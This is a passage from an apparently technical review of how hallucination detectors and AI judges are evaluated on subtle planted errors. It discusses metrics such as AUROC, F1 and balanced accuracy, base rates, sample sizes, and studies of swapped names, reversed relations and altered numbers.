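The shift was largest in the three open models. Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The values of d′ are rough, because z is infinite at a recall of 100% and researchers have to adjust such rates before using the formula. The errors were easy to catch, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a detailed account would hide a subtle error.

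The formulas also assume that the scores of faulty and correct texts are equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar assumption on the confidence of three small open models in their own answers, and the assumption failed in all 42 conditions. If the spreads are unequal, moving the threshold can change d′ slightly even when the detector's ability stays the same, so small differences in d′ between tiers are weak evidence that the detector's ability differs.

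### When to use AUROC

Entailment models and probes return a number rather than a verdict, so researchers can compare tiers without choosing a threshold. They can do this with AUROC, the chance that a faulty text scores as more suspect than a correct one. If three faulty texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one faulty and one correct text, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its main measure.

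AUROC is a good way to test whether a detector's scores separate subtle errors less well than gross ones. It is less useful for predicting what users will experience. Cacioli points out that two models with the same AUROC can have very different thresholds. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), a study of detecting machine-written text, also reports recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%. A graded test of hallucination detectors could do the same by setting the threshold separately for each tier, so that the detector flags 5% of that tier's correct texts. A fall in recall would then reflect poorer separation rather than a change in how often the detector flags text in general.

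An AI judge that answers only yes or no has a single operating point, so the AUROC calculated from its verdicts equals its balanced accuracy. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend that measure for choosing between judges. They start from Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. Balanced accuracy still depends somewhat on the threshold. In the table above, it falls from 80% to 76% when the threshold rises, although d′ barely changes.

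### The F1 trap

F1 takes no account of the correct texts that a detector rightly passes. On a set with equal numbers of faulty and correct texts, it works out as

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + false-alarm rate).

A detector that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1, so its F1 is 0.667 in every tier, however subtle the errors. A detector that flags half of all texts at random scores 0.5. F1 can therefore rise just because a detector flags more texts.

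This matters for reading the 2025 MedHallu results. On the hard tier, without the research passage, the small model Qwen2.5-3B had an F1 of 0.556 and GPT-4o mini had 0.446. On F1 alone, the smaller model appears better at catching subtle errors. Pandit and colleagues also report each model's overall precision, which can be combined with F1 to calculate the other rates. The last three rows of this table assume that half of the answers were false.

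| All tiers, without the passage | Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.606 | 0.607 |
| Precision | 0.495 | 0.772 |
| Implied recall | 78% | 50% |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 80% | 15% |
| Implied balanced accuracy | 49% | 68% |

Qwen2.5-3B flagged about four in five answers, whether they were true or false. Its precision of 0.495 is about what random flagging would give. GPT-4o mini missed half of the false answers but was better at telling false answers from true ones. The two models still have almost the same F1.

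Pandit and colleagues give precision only for all tiers together, so the rates within each tier are uncertain. If each model's false-alarm rate was the same in every tier, GPT-4o mini's recall was about 74% on easy answers, 50% on medium ones and 33% on hard ones. Under the same assumption, its balanced accuracy on the hard tier was about 59%, against 45% for Qwen2.5-3B, the reverse of their order by F1. GPT-4o, the best model in this part of the test, had an F1 of 0.625 on hard answers. That is also below the 0.667 it would have earned by flagging everything, but GPT-4o could still have had some ability to detect hallucinations in that tier.

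Changing the share of faulty texts can also reverse a ranking by F1. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations with a false-alarm rate of about 15%, and the second caught 57% with a rate of about 8%. The second judge had the higher F1, 0.47 to 0.45. If half the responses were violations, the same recalls and false-alarm rates would give the first judge the higher F1, 0.80 to 0.69. Two studies can therefore rank the same detectors differently even if each detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate in both.

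### When few texts contain an error

Test sets often contain as many faulty texts as correct ones, but in ordinary use errors may be much rarer. Suppose 5% of texts are faulty and a detector wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 texts, 50 are faulty, and the detector raises 95 false alarms on the 950 correct ones.

| Recall | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
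| 80% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 50% | 25 | 95 | 21% |

If recall falls from 80% to 50% as errors become subtler, precision falls from about 30% to 21%. A reviewer then finds one real error in about every five flags instead of one in every three or four, and the detector misses 25 of 50 errors instead of 10. On a balanced set, the same fall in recall would lower precision only from 89% to 83%.

Precision can also fall if subtle errors are rarer than gross ones, even when the detector handles both equally well. If 5% of texts contained a gross error and only 1% a subtle one, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate on both would have a precision of 30% for gross errors and 7% for subtle ones. This also lowers the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*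 (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure partly because the share of hallucinations affects it less.

Rare errors also make it hard to estimate how often a model hallucinates from how often a detector flags its output. In the example above, the detector flags 13.5% of texts at 80% recall and 12% at 50% recall. A developer who saw this small drop might conclude that the model had improved. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that uses the judge's error rates:

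Share of faulty texts = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

With the correct recall of 50%, this gives (12 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 5%. But a developer who measured recall on gross errors and still assumed 80% would get 2.9%, and would think that almost half of the errors had disappeared. The correction works only if the errors used to measure recall are about as subtle as those in the new texts.

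A detector with low recall can greatly undercount errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI judge monitoring agents that handled customers' transactions had a recall of about 20%. If such a judge flagged one item in ten, the true share of faulty items could be 29–56%. The paper presents this range only as an order of magnitude, because it measured recall over patterns of error rather than individual turns of conversation.

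### Locating and correcting the error

In a yes/no test, a detector gets credit for flagging an error even if its reason is wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore checked their judges' reasons and found that 98.1% of correct rejections named the criterion that the recommendation had broken. Asking the detector to locate the error is a stricter test. It also makes guessing less likely to succeed, since a random choice finds the faulty sentence in a ten-sentence text one time in ten.

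*Medmarks* (2026) describes a medical test set, MEDEC, that separates three tasks: flagging a clinical note that contains an error, identifying the faulty sentence, and writing a corrected version. On the first two, models from 2024 such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reached accuracies of 0.70 and 0.66, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025). For correction, the best model scored 0.70 and the best doctor 0.77. These correction scores are not comparable with the accuracies, because a corrected sentence can share most of its words with the reference text it is scored against and still contain the error. One system in the related competition scored only 0.52 at both flagging and locating errors, but its corrections scored 0.78 on measures of similarity to the reference.

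*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can correct a mistake once they are shown where it is, but can't reliably find it themselves. A test that gives the model the error's location therefore measures only its ability to correct the error.

The answer format can also affect how readily a model flags text as wrong. When Iwamoto and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to copy out the faulty sentences from newspaper articles with planted errors, its recall was 46.1% and its precision 41.7%. When they asked it to mark the faulty words, its recall was 38.8% and its precision 78.7%. The units differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the model seems to have flagged more freely when asked for whole sentences. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had higher recall on sentences, at 48.5%, but fewer than one in ten of the sentences it picked contained an error.

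Difficulty labels can also make a decline harder to interpret. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests detection, location and correction separately on clinical cases labelled easy, medium or hard. The labels reflect how clear the clinical signs are, how rare the disease is, how many steps of reasoning the case requires and how long the text is. A longer text has more sentences to choose from, so the error could be harder to locate even if it were no subtler.

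### Ranking texts by how wrong they are

Some detectors grade a text, so a researcher can test whether the grade falls as the text gets worse. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues ran this test at the French research institute EURECOM and reported it in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), an expanded version of a 2025 publication with the same experiment.

The researchers took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a reference answer of 250 to 700 characters. A language model paraphrased each answer, and a program picked out facts such as dates, names and quantities, leaving out any that shared words with the question. The model ranked these facts by importance. The program then divided them into four groups, each mixing more and less important facts, and the model falsified one more group at each step. This produced five answers per question, from a correct paraphrase to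 a version with about 20% of its facts intact. In an answer about American independence, 4 July 1776 becomes 5 August 1776, then 5 August 1781, and by the last version the colonies are escaping Spanish rule.

To check the method, two evaluators compared the altered answers for 20 questions with versions written by an expert, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference in 82.5% of the comparisons, but their individual choices agreed little more often than expected by chance.

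Six open models then acted as judges. Each received the question, the reference answer and one of the five answers, and graded that answer from 1 to 5. As an alternative to these judges, Gharsallah and colleagues tested two versions of RAGAS, a pipeline that splits both the answer and the reference into claims and compares them. The standard version uses GPT-4o mini. In their own version, an open model splits the text and a small entailment model compares the claims.

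The measure of success was two correlations between the level of falsification and the grade. Pearson's correlation is −1 if the grade falls in a straight line as the level rises. Kendall's is −1 if the grade falls with every rise in level, even if the drops are uneven.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
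| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Own pipeline | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Own pipeline | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Every pipeline did better than every judge. Llama 3.3 70B appears in both groups and did better in a pipeline than as a judge, so the method seems to matter as well as the model. But the task suits the pipelines, because the researchers made answers worse by falsifying a larger share of their facts, and a pipeline's score depends on the share of claims that match. The RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, which is close to the share of facts left intact. A judge with only five grades has less room to separate the worst versions, since the lowest grade covers any answer that is "mostly factually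 incorrect".

The experiment also varies the number of errors, not the subtlety of each one. At every level, the model was told to make replacements that would seem plausible to a non-expert. A detector can also achieve a strong correlation without noticing the smallest change. If a judge graded the five answers 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1, Pearson's correlation would be −0.97, even though the judge had given full marks to the first falsified answer.

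Some of the steps are also uneven. In an answer about tied votes in the US Senate, "a total of 264 times" becomes "approximately 264 times", which is hardly false. In another, about a Stephen Foster song, the first falsified version names a different composer in one sentence and Foster in the next, so a reader could notice the contradiction without the reference. Gharsallah and colleagues did not include label-preserving edits, so a method that reacted to any change of wording could also have done well. The judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well below the frontier models of 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether today's best judges would lose to a pipeline, especially on single subtle errors.

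### How many texts a tier needs

A recall of 80% measured on 100 faulty texts has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.078). With 400 texts, the margin halves to about 4 points. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of medical imaging knowledge with graded tiers, uses the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For 80 of 100 faulty texts detected, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87%.

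The difference between two tiers is less certain than either score. If a detector catches 80 of 100 gross errors and 70 of 100 subtle ones in unrelated texts, the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of about 12, so there may be no real decline. Many studies don't report such margins. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Arawjo also recommends comparing results on the same items where possible, because this removes differences between items that are unrelated to the comparison.

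A researcher can do this by planting a gross error and a subtle one in separate copies of each source text. McNemar's test then uses only the texts on which the two results differ. Suppose the 100 gross and 100 subtle errors come from the same 100 texts:

| | Subtle error caught | Subtle error missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gross error caught | 66 | 14 |
| Gross error missed | 4 | 16 |

Recall is again 80% and 70%. In 82 texts the detector caught both errors or neither, so those texts provide no evidence of a difference. It caught only the gross error in 14 texts and only the subtle one in 4. If subtlety made no difference, these 18 texts should split like coin tosses, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The paired test therefore gives fairly good evidence of a decline, which the unpaired comparison could not establish. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives an approximate formula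 for the test, but *MRI-Eval* uses the exact coin-toss calculation when fewer than 25 items have differing results, as here.

The same test can compare faulty texts with their correct twins. The researcher counts the pairs in which the detector flags only the faulty text, subtracts the pairs in which it flags only the correct one, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. A pair in which the detector flags both texts adds to neither count, so a detector can't improve its result by flagging everything.

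Repeated runs on the same texts do not enlarge the sample the way new texts do. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 usable judgements on only 19 tasks, so they calculated their margins of error by treating all the judgements on each task as a group.

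## Small changes to names, relations and wording

A writer can reverse the meaning of a sentence without changing any of its words. These two summaries of the Velotine report form a minimal pair:

- Correct: "Velotine helped patients who took it early but not those who took it late."
- Faulty: "Velotine helped patients who took it late but not those who took it early."

Both contain the same 14 words, so a method that only counts the words a summary shares with its source gives them the same score. A swapped name causes a milder version of this problem. If the report says the trial took place in Arden but a summary says Barden, only one word fails to match.

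### One minimal pair, two detectors

An entailment model processes word order as well as vocabulary, so it can in principle distinguish the two versions. But supported claims often closely resemble their sources, so the model may have learned to treat resemblance as a sign of support. Suppose it gives the correct summary a support score of 0.95 and the reversed one 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the model still passes both.

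An AI judge can catch the contradiction by finding the sentence about patients who took the drug later, who "had no benefit", and comparing it with the claim that Velotine helped them. A less careful judge might check only that the report mentions an early group, a late group and a benefit for one of them, and pass the faulty summary. The judge may also have learned that migraine drugs often work better when patients take them early. That knowledge favours the right verdict here, but it would favour the wrong one if the trial had found that only late doses worked.

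### Tests of summaries, 2021 to 2023

GO FIGURE, a framework that Gabriel and colleagues published in 2021, tested whether a detector's score fell as more errors were inserted into summaries. The number of errors doesn't measure how hard each one is to notice, so *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) used one error at a time. Crowd workers edited summaries of 200 news articles as little as possible, which produced 889 minimal pairs. The researchers told workers what type of error to introduce for half the articles and let them make any error for the rest.

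The study distinguishes seven types of error. In six of them, the worker changes an action, a person or thing, or a circumstance such as a time or place, using information either from the article or from outside it. The seventh is a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing.

Ma and colleagues tested twelve automatic methods, all older than today's AI judges. They measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the faulty summary gets the lower score. The table shows results for three of the methods on the assigned errors. BARTScore measures the probability that a summarisation model assigns to the summary given the article, QAFactEval compares the summary with the article through questions and answers, and BLEU counts shared sequences of words.

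| Type of error | BARTScore | QAFactEval | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, from the article | 96.6% | 79.3% | 39.7% |
| Action, from outside | 94.7% | 86.8% | 61.8% |
| Person or thing, from the article | 93.0% | 91.4% | 60.9% |
| Person or thing, from outside | 97.4% | 90.4% | 87.0% |
| Circumstance, from the article | 85.4% | 81.7% | 53.7% |
| Circumstance, from outside | 85.9% | 85.9% | 74.4% |
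| Wrong reference | 86.7% | 70.4% | 86.7% |

With the three kinds of error combined, all twelve methods were less consistent on errors built from the article than on errors built from outside material. The difference was one point for BARTScore (92.3% against 93.3%) but about 25 points for BLEU (51.5% against 76.2%). This is good evidence that word overlap hides small errors, because BLEU depends entirely on overlap and its consistency fell most when the wrong words also appeared in the source.

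The most consistent methods were not the best at separating faulty summaries from correct ones in general. BARTScore had the highest consistency, 91.9%, but its AUROC was only 0.60, the fifth highest. QAFactEval had the best AUROC, 0.72, with a consistency of 84.0%. Suppose, for example, that a method gives one correct summary 0.9 and its faulty twin 0.8, and gives another pair 0.5 and 0.4. Its consistency is 100%, but its AUROC is only 0.75 because the faulty summary with 0.8 outscores the correct one with 0.5. Someone checking a single summary has no correct twin for comparison, so AUROC better reflects how well a method will work for them.

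The errors that workers chose freely were often harder to detect. In an article about a burglary in London, the thieves enter through an elevator shaft that several businesses use. The correct summary calls the shaft "communal". One worker changed the shaft to a staircase, and nine of the twelve methods gave the faulty version a lower score. Another changed "communal" to "private", and only four methods scored that version lower. To catch this error, a detector has to connect "private" with the fact that several businesses use the shaft. Ma and colleagues picked this case to illustrate a difficult edit, so it doesn't show how common such edits are. But AUROC was generally lower across the whole free-choice set.

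SummEdits, a 2023 test set from Laban and colleagues, added many edits that left the summaries factually consistent. A language model made small changes to verified summaries, and annotators decided which changes introduced an inconsistency. GPT-4, the best model tested, scored about eight points below the estimated human level.

### How 2024 judges handled altered answers

Two studies planted errors in the kind of long answers that chatbots write. One of them, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then alter its own answers in 22 ways, from spelling mistakes to false facts. People checked the changes. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 516 contained only harmless edits, so a judge should have marked down the other 1,884. The five LLM judges missed more than half of the errors on average,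 even with the best instructions.

Results depended heavily on what the judge could compare, which the average does not show. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo missed four kinds of factual error when it graded the altered answer alone, when it chose between the altered and original answers, and when it received the original as a reference.

| Change to the answer | Missed when graded alone | Missed when choosing between the two | Missed with the original as reference |
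|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Fact reversed | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Fact replaced by a similar false one | 51% | 39% | 1% |
| False fact added | 56% | 36% | 3% |

The columns use different definitions of a miss. An answer graded alone counted as missed if its grade stayed the same as the original's, whereas with a reference it counted as missed only if it got full marks. A judge that rarely gives full marks will therefore look good in the last column. Llama 3 70B missed just 1% of factual errors with a reference, but it also withheld full marks from 87% of the harmless edits. Its balanced accuracy works out at about 56%. GPT-4 Turbo missed 11% of factual errors and withheld full marks from 37% of harmless edits, for a balanced accuracy of about 76%. (Both figures are approximate because the harmless edits came from all kinds of answers.)

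When GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer on its own, adding a scoring rubric raised the share of factual errors it missed from 54% to 73%, but cut false alarms on harmless edits from 29% to 4%. Balanced accuracy therefore rose slightly, from about 59% to 62%. Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may not help a judge detect subtler errors, but given the results on harmless edits, the rubric seems mainly to have made the judge less likely to deduct marks. The rubric's scale ran only from 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction.

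Sometimes a judge mentioned an error in its explanation but did not lower the grade. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo to grade factual answers for hallucination alone, it failed to penalise 356 of the 483 altered answers, but its explanations mentioned a mistake in 111 of those 356. Counting these explanations as detections would raise its recall from 26% to 49%, so an experiment that records only the grade can understate how many errors a judge detects.

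Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, sorted errors by how much text they affected. Their test set, KUDGE, includes Korean answers that human graders had rated highly. An annotator falsified a word, a sentence or a whole paragraph in each, and the researchers kept only the 54 answers in which all three reviewers confirmed the error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then assessed each answer, and the researchers read their feedback to see whether it identified the error.

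| What the annotator changed | Answers | GPT-4o found | Claude 3.5 Sonnet found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| A paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |

Both models found almost none of the single-word errors. The numbers are small, but the gap between single-word and longer changes is unlikely to be due to chance. The study can't separate subtlety from quantity, though, because a falsified paragraph contains more false text for a detector to find. The researchers also discarded 34 answers because reviewers couldn't identify an error in them, and these may have included some of the subtlest errors.

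When GPT-4o and Claude saw the original and the falsified answer together, they chose the original in 67% and 69% of the 54 pairs. GPT-4o gave the correct reason for only 26 pairs and invented a false one for 13, while Claude gave the correct reason for 32 and invented a false one for 16. Two reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, chose the original in 43% and 39% of pairs. With 54 pairs the margin of error is about 13 points, so the reward models' results are compatible with guessing.

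### Altered scientific paragraphs

A much larger test of the same idea showed no steady trend. *SciHallu* (Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori, 2025) used paragraphs from 2,377 research papers published between 2018 and 2021, mostly before AI-written text was common. GPT-4o mini altered words, sentences or whole paragraphs at three levels of severity, and made harmless edits to other paragraphs for comparison. After filtering, the set had 62,596 items. Six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters then labeled each paragraph as containing a hallucination or not.

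| Model | Recall, words | Recall, sentences | Recall, paragraphs | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 36% | 49% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 33% | 30% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 42% | 41% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 8B | 95% | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% | 92% | 82% | 48% |
| Phi-4 14B | 82% | 86% | 87% | 26% |

Mistral 7B and Phi-4 did better as the altered passage grew, Qwen3 did worst on whole paragraphs, and the two Llama models barely changed. DeepSeek-Qwen flagged nearly all the altered passages, but it also flagged 93% of the harmless paragraphs. Its balanced accuracy on altered words was 51%, about the same as guessing. Phi-4, the best model in the test, declined only slightly, from 81% on altered paragraphs to 78% on altered words.

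The way the errors were generated may explain why word-level errors were not clearly harder to detect. The definition of a word-level hallucination included words that make no sense in context, and some of these paragraphs had unusually high perplexity, so odd wording could have made them easier to detect. GPT-4o mini could also make any number of changes to a paragraph. It wrote five versions of each, and the researchers kept the hallucinated version with the lowest combined score for perplexity and for similarity to the original and to the paper's abstract. Choosing dissimilar versions makes it more likely that the text contains an error, but it tends to discard the subtlest errors.

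When the models had to name the size of the alteration, they labelled fewer than 3% of word-level errors correctly. Hossain and colleagues conclude that these errors were the hardest to detect. However, Phi-4 had flagged 82% of them in the yes/no test and labelled only 0.3% correctly by size, so it evidently misjudged how much text was wrong in most of the paragraphs it flagged.

### Repairing an error with and without help

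*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) used newer models and directly compared four types of small error. It started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, largely about code, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made a faulty version of each answer for each type of error, 2,000 in all. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the faulty answers, either on their own or with simulated user feedback that explained the correction. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error.

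| Planted error | Example | Gemini 3 Flash, alone | Gemini, with feedback | Qwen3-8B, alone | Qwen, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed cause | Inflation raised interest rates → interest rates raised inflation | 86.6% | 97.2% | 52.6% | 78.9% |
| Reversed operator | Install only for administrators → install only for others | 88.5% | 95.5% | 49.4% | 82.1% |
| Swapped name | The pandas code library → the numpy library | 85.1% | 94.8% | 47.4% | 83.1% |
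| Crucial omission | Delete inactive users → delete users | 85.0% | 94.9% | 47.5% | 79.1% |

These repair rates are only indirect evidence about detection. A model could detect an error and fail to correct it, or remove one by chance while rewriting the passage. The instructions for revising alone were to produce a better answer, with no mention of an error. In a smaller experiment, telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the repair rate by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. This suggests that Qwen could correct some errors once the feedback prompted it to look for them.

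The study also tested detection more directly by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the original answer and the faulty one. It chose the original in 96.6% of cases with a reversed cause, 98.7% with an omission, 99.2% with a reversed operator and 99.4% with a swapped name. The 2024 judges in KUDGE scored far lower, at 67–69%, although KUDGE's Korean questions tested different knowledge.

The same judge did much worse when the two answers also differed in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the error only with feedback, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the revisions made with and without feedback. The judge chose the corrected revision in 54.6% of cases and the one that still contained the error in 39.0%, with the rest ties. The researchers suggest that the judge gave too much weight to style, since revisions made without feedback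 changed tone and formatting more and content less.

Selection also accounts for part of the drop, because the 205 cases contain errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix alone and that are probably hard for related models too. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen, it picked the corrected revision in 87.7% of cases where it could repair the same error in its own revision without help, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. So errors that a model can't repair alone are also harder for it to recognise, but it still recognised most of them. A near-perfect score on minimal pairs shown side by side is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will do when the texts also differ in style, length or emphasis.

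### Which changes are hardest to catch

The studies don't consistently show whether swapped names or reversed relations are harder to detect or repair. In BUMP, for errors built from the article's own information, QAFactEval was more consistent on wrong people and things than on wrong actions (91% against 79%), while BARTScore was slightly more consistent on wrong actions (97% against 93%). In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo missed a few more swapped names than reversed facts, both when grading alone and with a reference. In the 2026 repair study, both models working alone repaired swapped names less often than either kind of reversal, by only 1.5 to 5 points. With feedback, Qwen repaired swapped names most often. With 500 answers per type, the margin of error on each rate is 3 to 4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

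Studies agree more closely that small errors are easier to detect when the judge sees the correct version beside the faulty one. GPT-4 Turbo missed fewer swaps and reversals that way. The two judges in KUDGE each found 9 errors in single answers, but in pairs one correctly identified 26 and the other 32. Users have this advantage only when a trustworthy source covers the disputed detail.

Errors that reuse the source's own wording also tend to be harder to detect with methods that depend on matching. BUMP is the main evidence for this. Yamada and Arase's 2026 detector is consistent with it, catching most invented additions but few contradictions. No study here repeats BUMP's comparison using a recent frontier model, so the difference may be much smaller for today's AI judges.

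### When a judge prefers its own knowledge to the source

A source does not help if the judge ignores it. Lee and colleagues tested judges that had to grade by a wrong reference answer, which they created with two kinds of swap. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the dataset. For a question about a goalkeeper, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

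Random swaps lowered accuracy more than plausible ones. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points with random swaps and 22.0 with plausible ones, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 59.8 and 13.2. The judge model had to accept the replacement, and it rejected replacements more often the more they conflicted with its prior knowledge. Random replacements should have been easier to handle if the task had been to detect the wrong name.

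Overruling the source can cause a false alarm or a missed error, depending on the text's content. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on the science questions with random swaps. Its two reasoning models are versions of Qwen3 that work through a problem before answering.

| Judge | Answer agrees with the swapped reference (should pass) | Answer contradicts it but is true in reality (should fail) |
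|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the reference. The small Qwen3 model instead accepted 76% of the answers that contradicted the reference, apparently because they matched what it had learned in training. In grounded checking, a judge may therefore miss a swapped name when the swap makes the text agree with what the model has already learned. GPT-5 accepted only 8% of such answers, so newer models may have largely overcome the problem, but the experiment covered short factual questions, not summaries or long documents.

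The strength of the model's belief seems to matter as well as its content. Accuracy fell more when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, and more on questions about permanent facts than on questions about facts that change quickly. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made accuracy fall even further with random swaps on science questions, by 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this reasoning had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one, and in all of them GPT-4o had used outside knowledge to overrule the reference. In one, the reference and the answer under review both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the enemy should have been Shere Khan.

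## Changed numbers

Numbers are useful for studying subtle errors because a researcher can measure how far a wrong one is from the truth. The Velotine trial had 240 adults, and a summary could wrongly give 241, 300 or 2,400. Unlike names, numbers also require a detector to have some rule for how close is close enough. For example, "about 250 adults" is a fair rounding, but "250 adults" is false if read strictly.

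Near misses seem to be common in practice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 cases of hallucination in an AI system's answers to questions about heart guidelines. Wrong numeric thresholds accounted for 42.4% of them and invented attributions for 10.2%. An automatic checker had flagged all 59 first, so these figures leave out any errors it missed. Iwamoto and colleagues found that most of the 375 wrong numerical answers they examined from HaluEval, a test set of deliberately induced hallucinations, had the same number of digits as the correct answer.

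### Six ways to alter a number

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested detectors on QuanTemp, a collection of real claims about numbers that fact-checking organisations had rated, each with a long evidence text. The researchers kept 260 true claims and 604 false ones, left out those rated "conflicting", and removed the summaries of the verdicts so that detectors had to work from the evidence. A program then altered the numbers in six ways, and the researchers discarded any invalid altered claims.

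| Edit | Original | Still true | Made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
| Rounding | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random replacement | 100,000 | – | 423,823 |
| Masking | 100,000 | – | ###### |
| Negative sign | 4% | – | -4% |

Each of the first three edits has one version that preserves the claim's label and one that flips it. The other three only turn true claims into false ones. The program applied the same edits to claims that were already false, and those claims stayed false.

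Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, repeated the test with newer models and then trained small models on altered claims. The next table combines results from both studies. It shows recall on true claims edited to be false, when the detector received only the claim, the evidence and an instruction to answer true or false.

| Detector | Rounding | Words | Range | Random | Negative | Masked |
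|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 68% | 57% | 75% | 79% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 88% | 69% | 82% | 91% | 63% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 94% | 86% | 92% | 89% | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | 93% | 86% | 93% | 90% | 39% | 17% |

GPT-5.4 Pro averages 74% across all six edits. Without the negative-sign and mask edits, the average would be about 90%, and both are doubtful tests of whether a detector can detect a wrong number.

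A masked claim contains no number to check. One such claim is that state offices have bought "more than $#########" worth of vehicles. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that the evidence supported a figure of more than $11 million, treated the mask as a placeholder for that figure, and answered "true". The expected answer was "false", but a claim with a blank is arguably undetermined, and the detectors could not give that answer. Their low scores probably reflect how they interpret blanks more than how well they compare figures.

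Negative signs have a similar problem, since many models took the minus sign for a typing error or a misplaced hyphen, as a human reader might. The set is also small, with 51 claims in the first study and 52 in the second, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 39% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Its apparent advantage over GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

### Why the drop from the baseline misleads

Both studies report each score as a difference from a baseline, which is the detector's accuracy on the unaltered true claims. GPT-5 has a baseline of 76%, so its 94% on falsely rounded values appears as a gain of 17 points. GPT-4o mini has a baseline of 85% and appears to lose 17 points. Altering the claims is unlikely to have made them easier for GPT-5 to judge.

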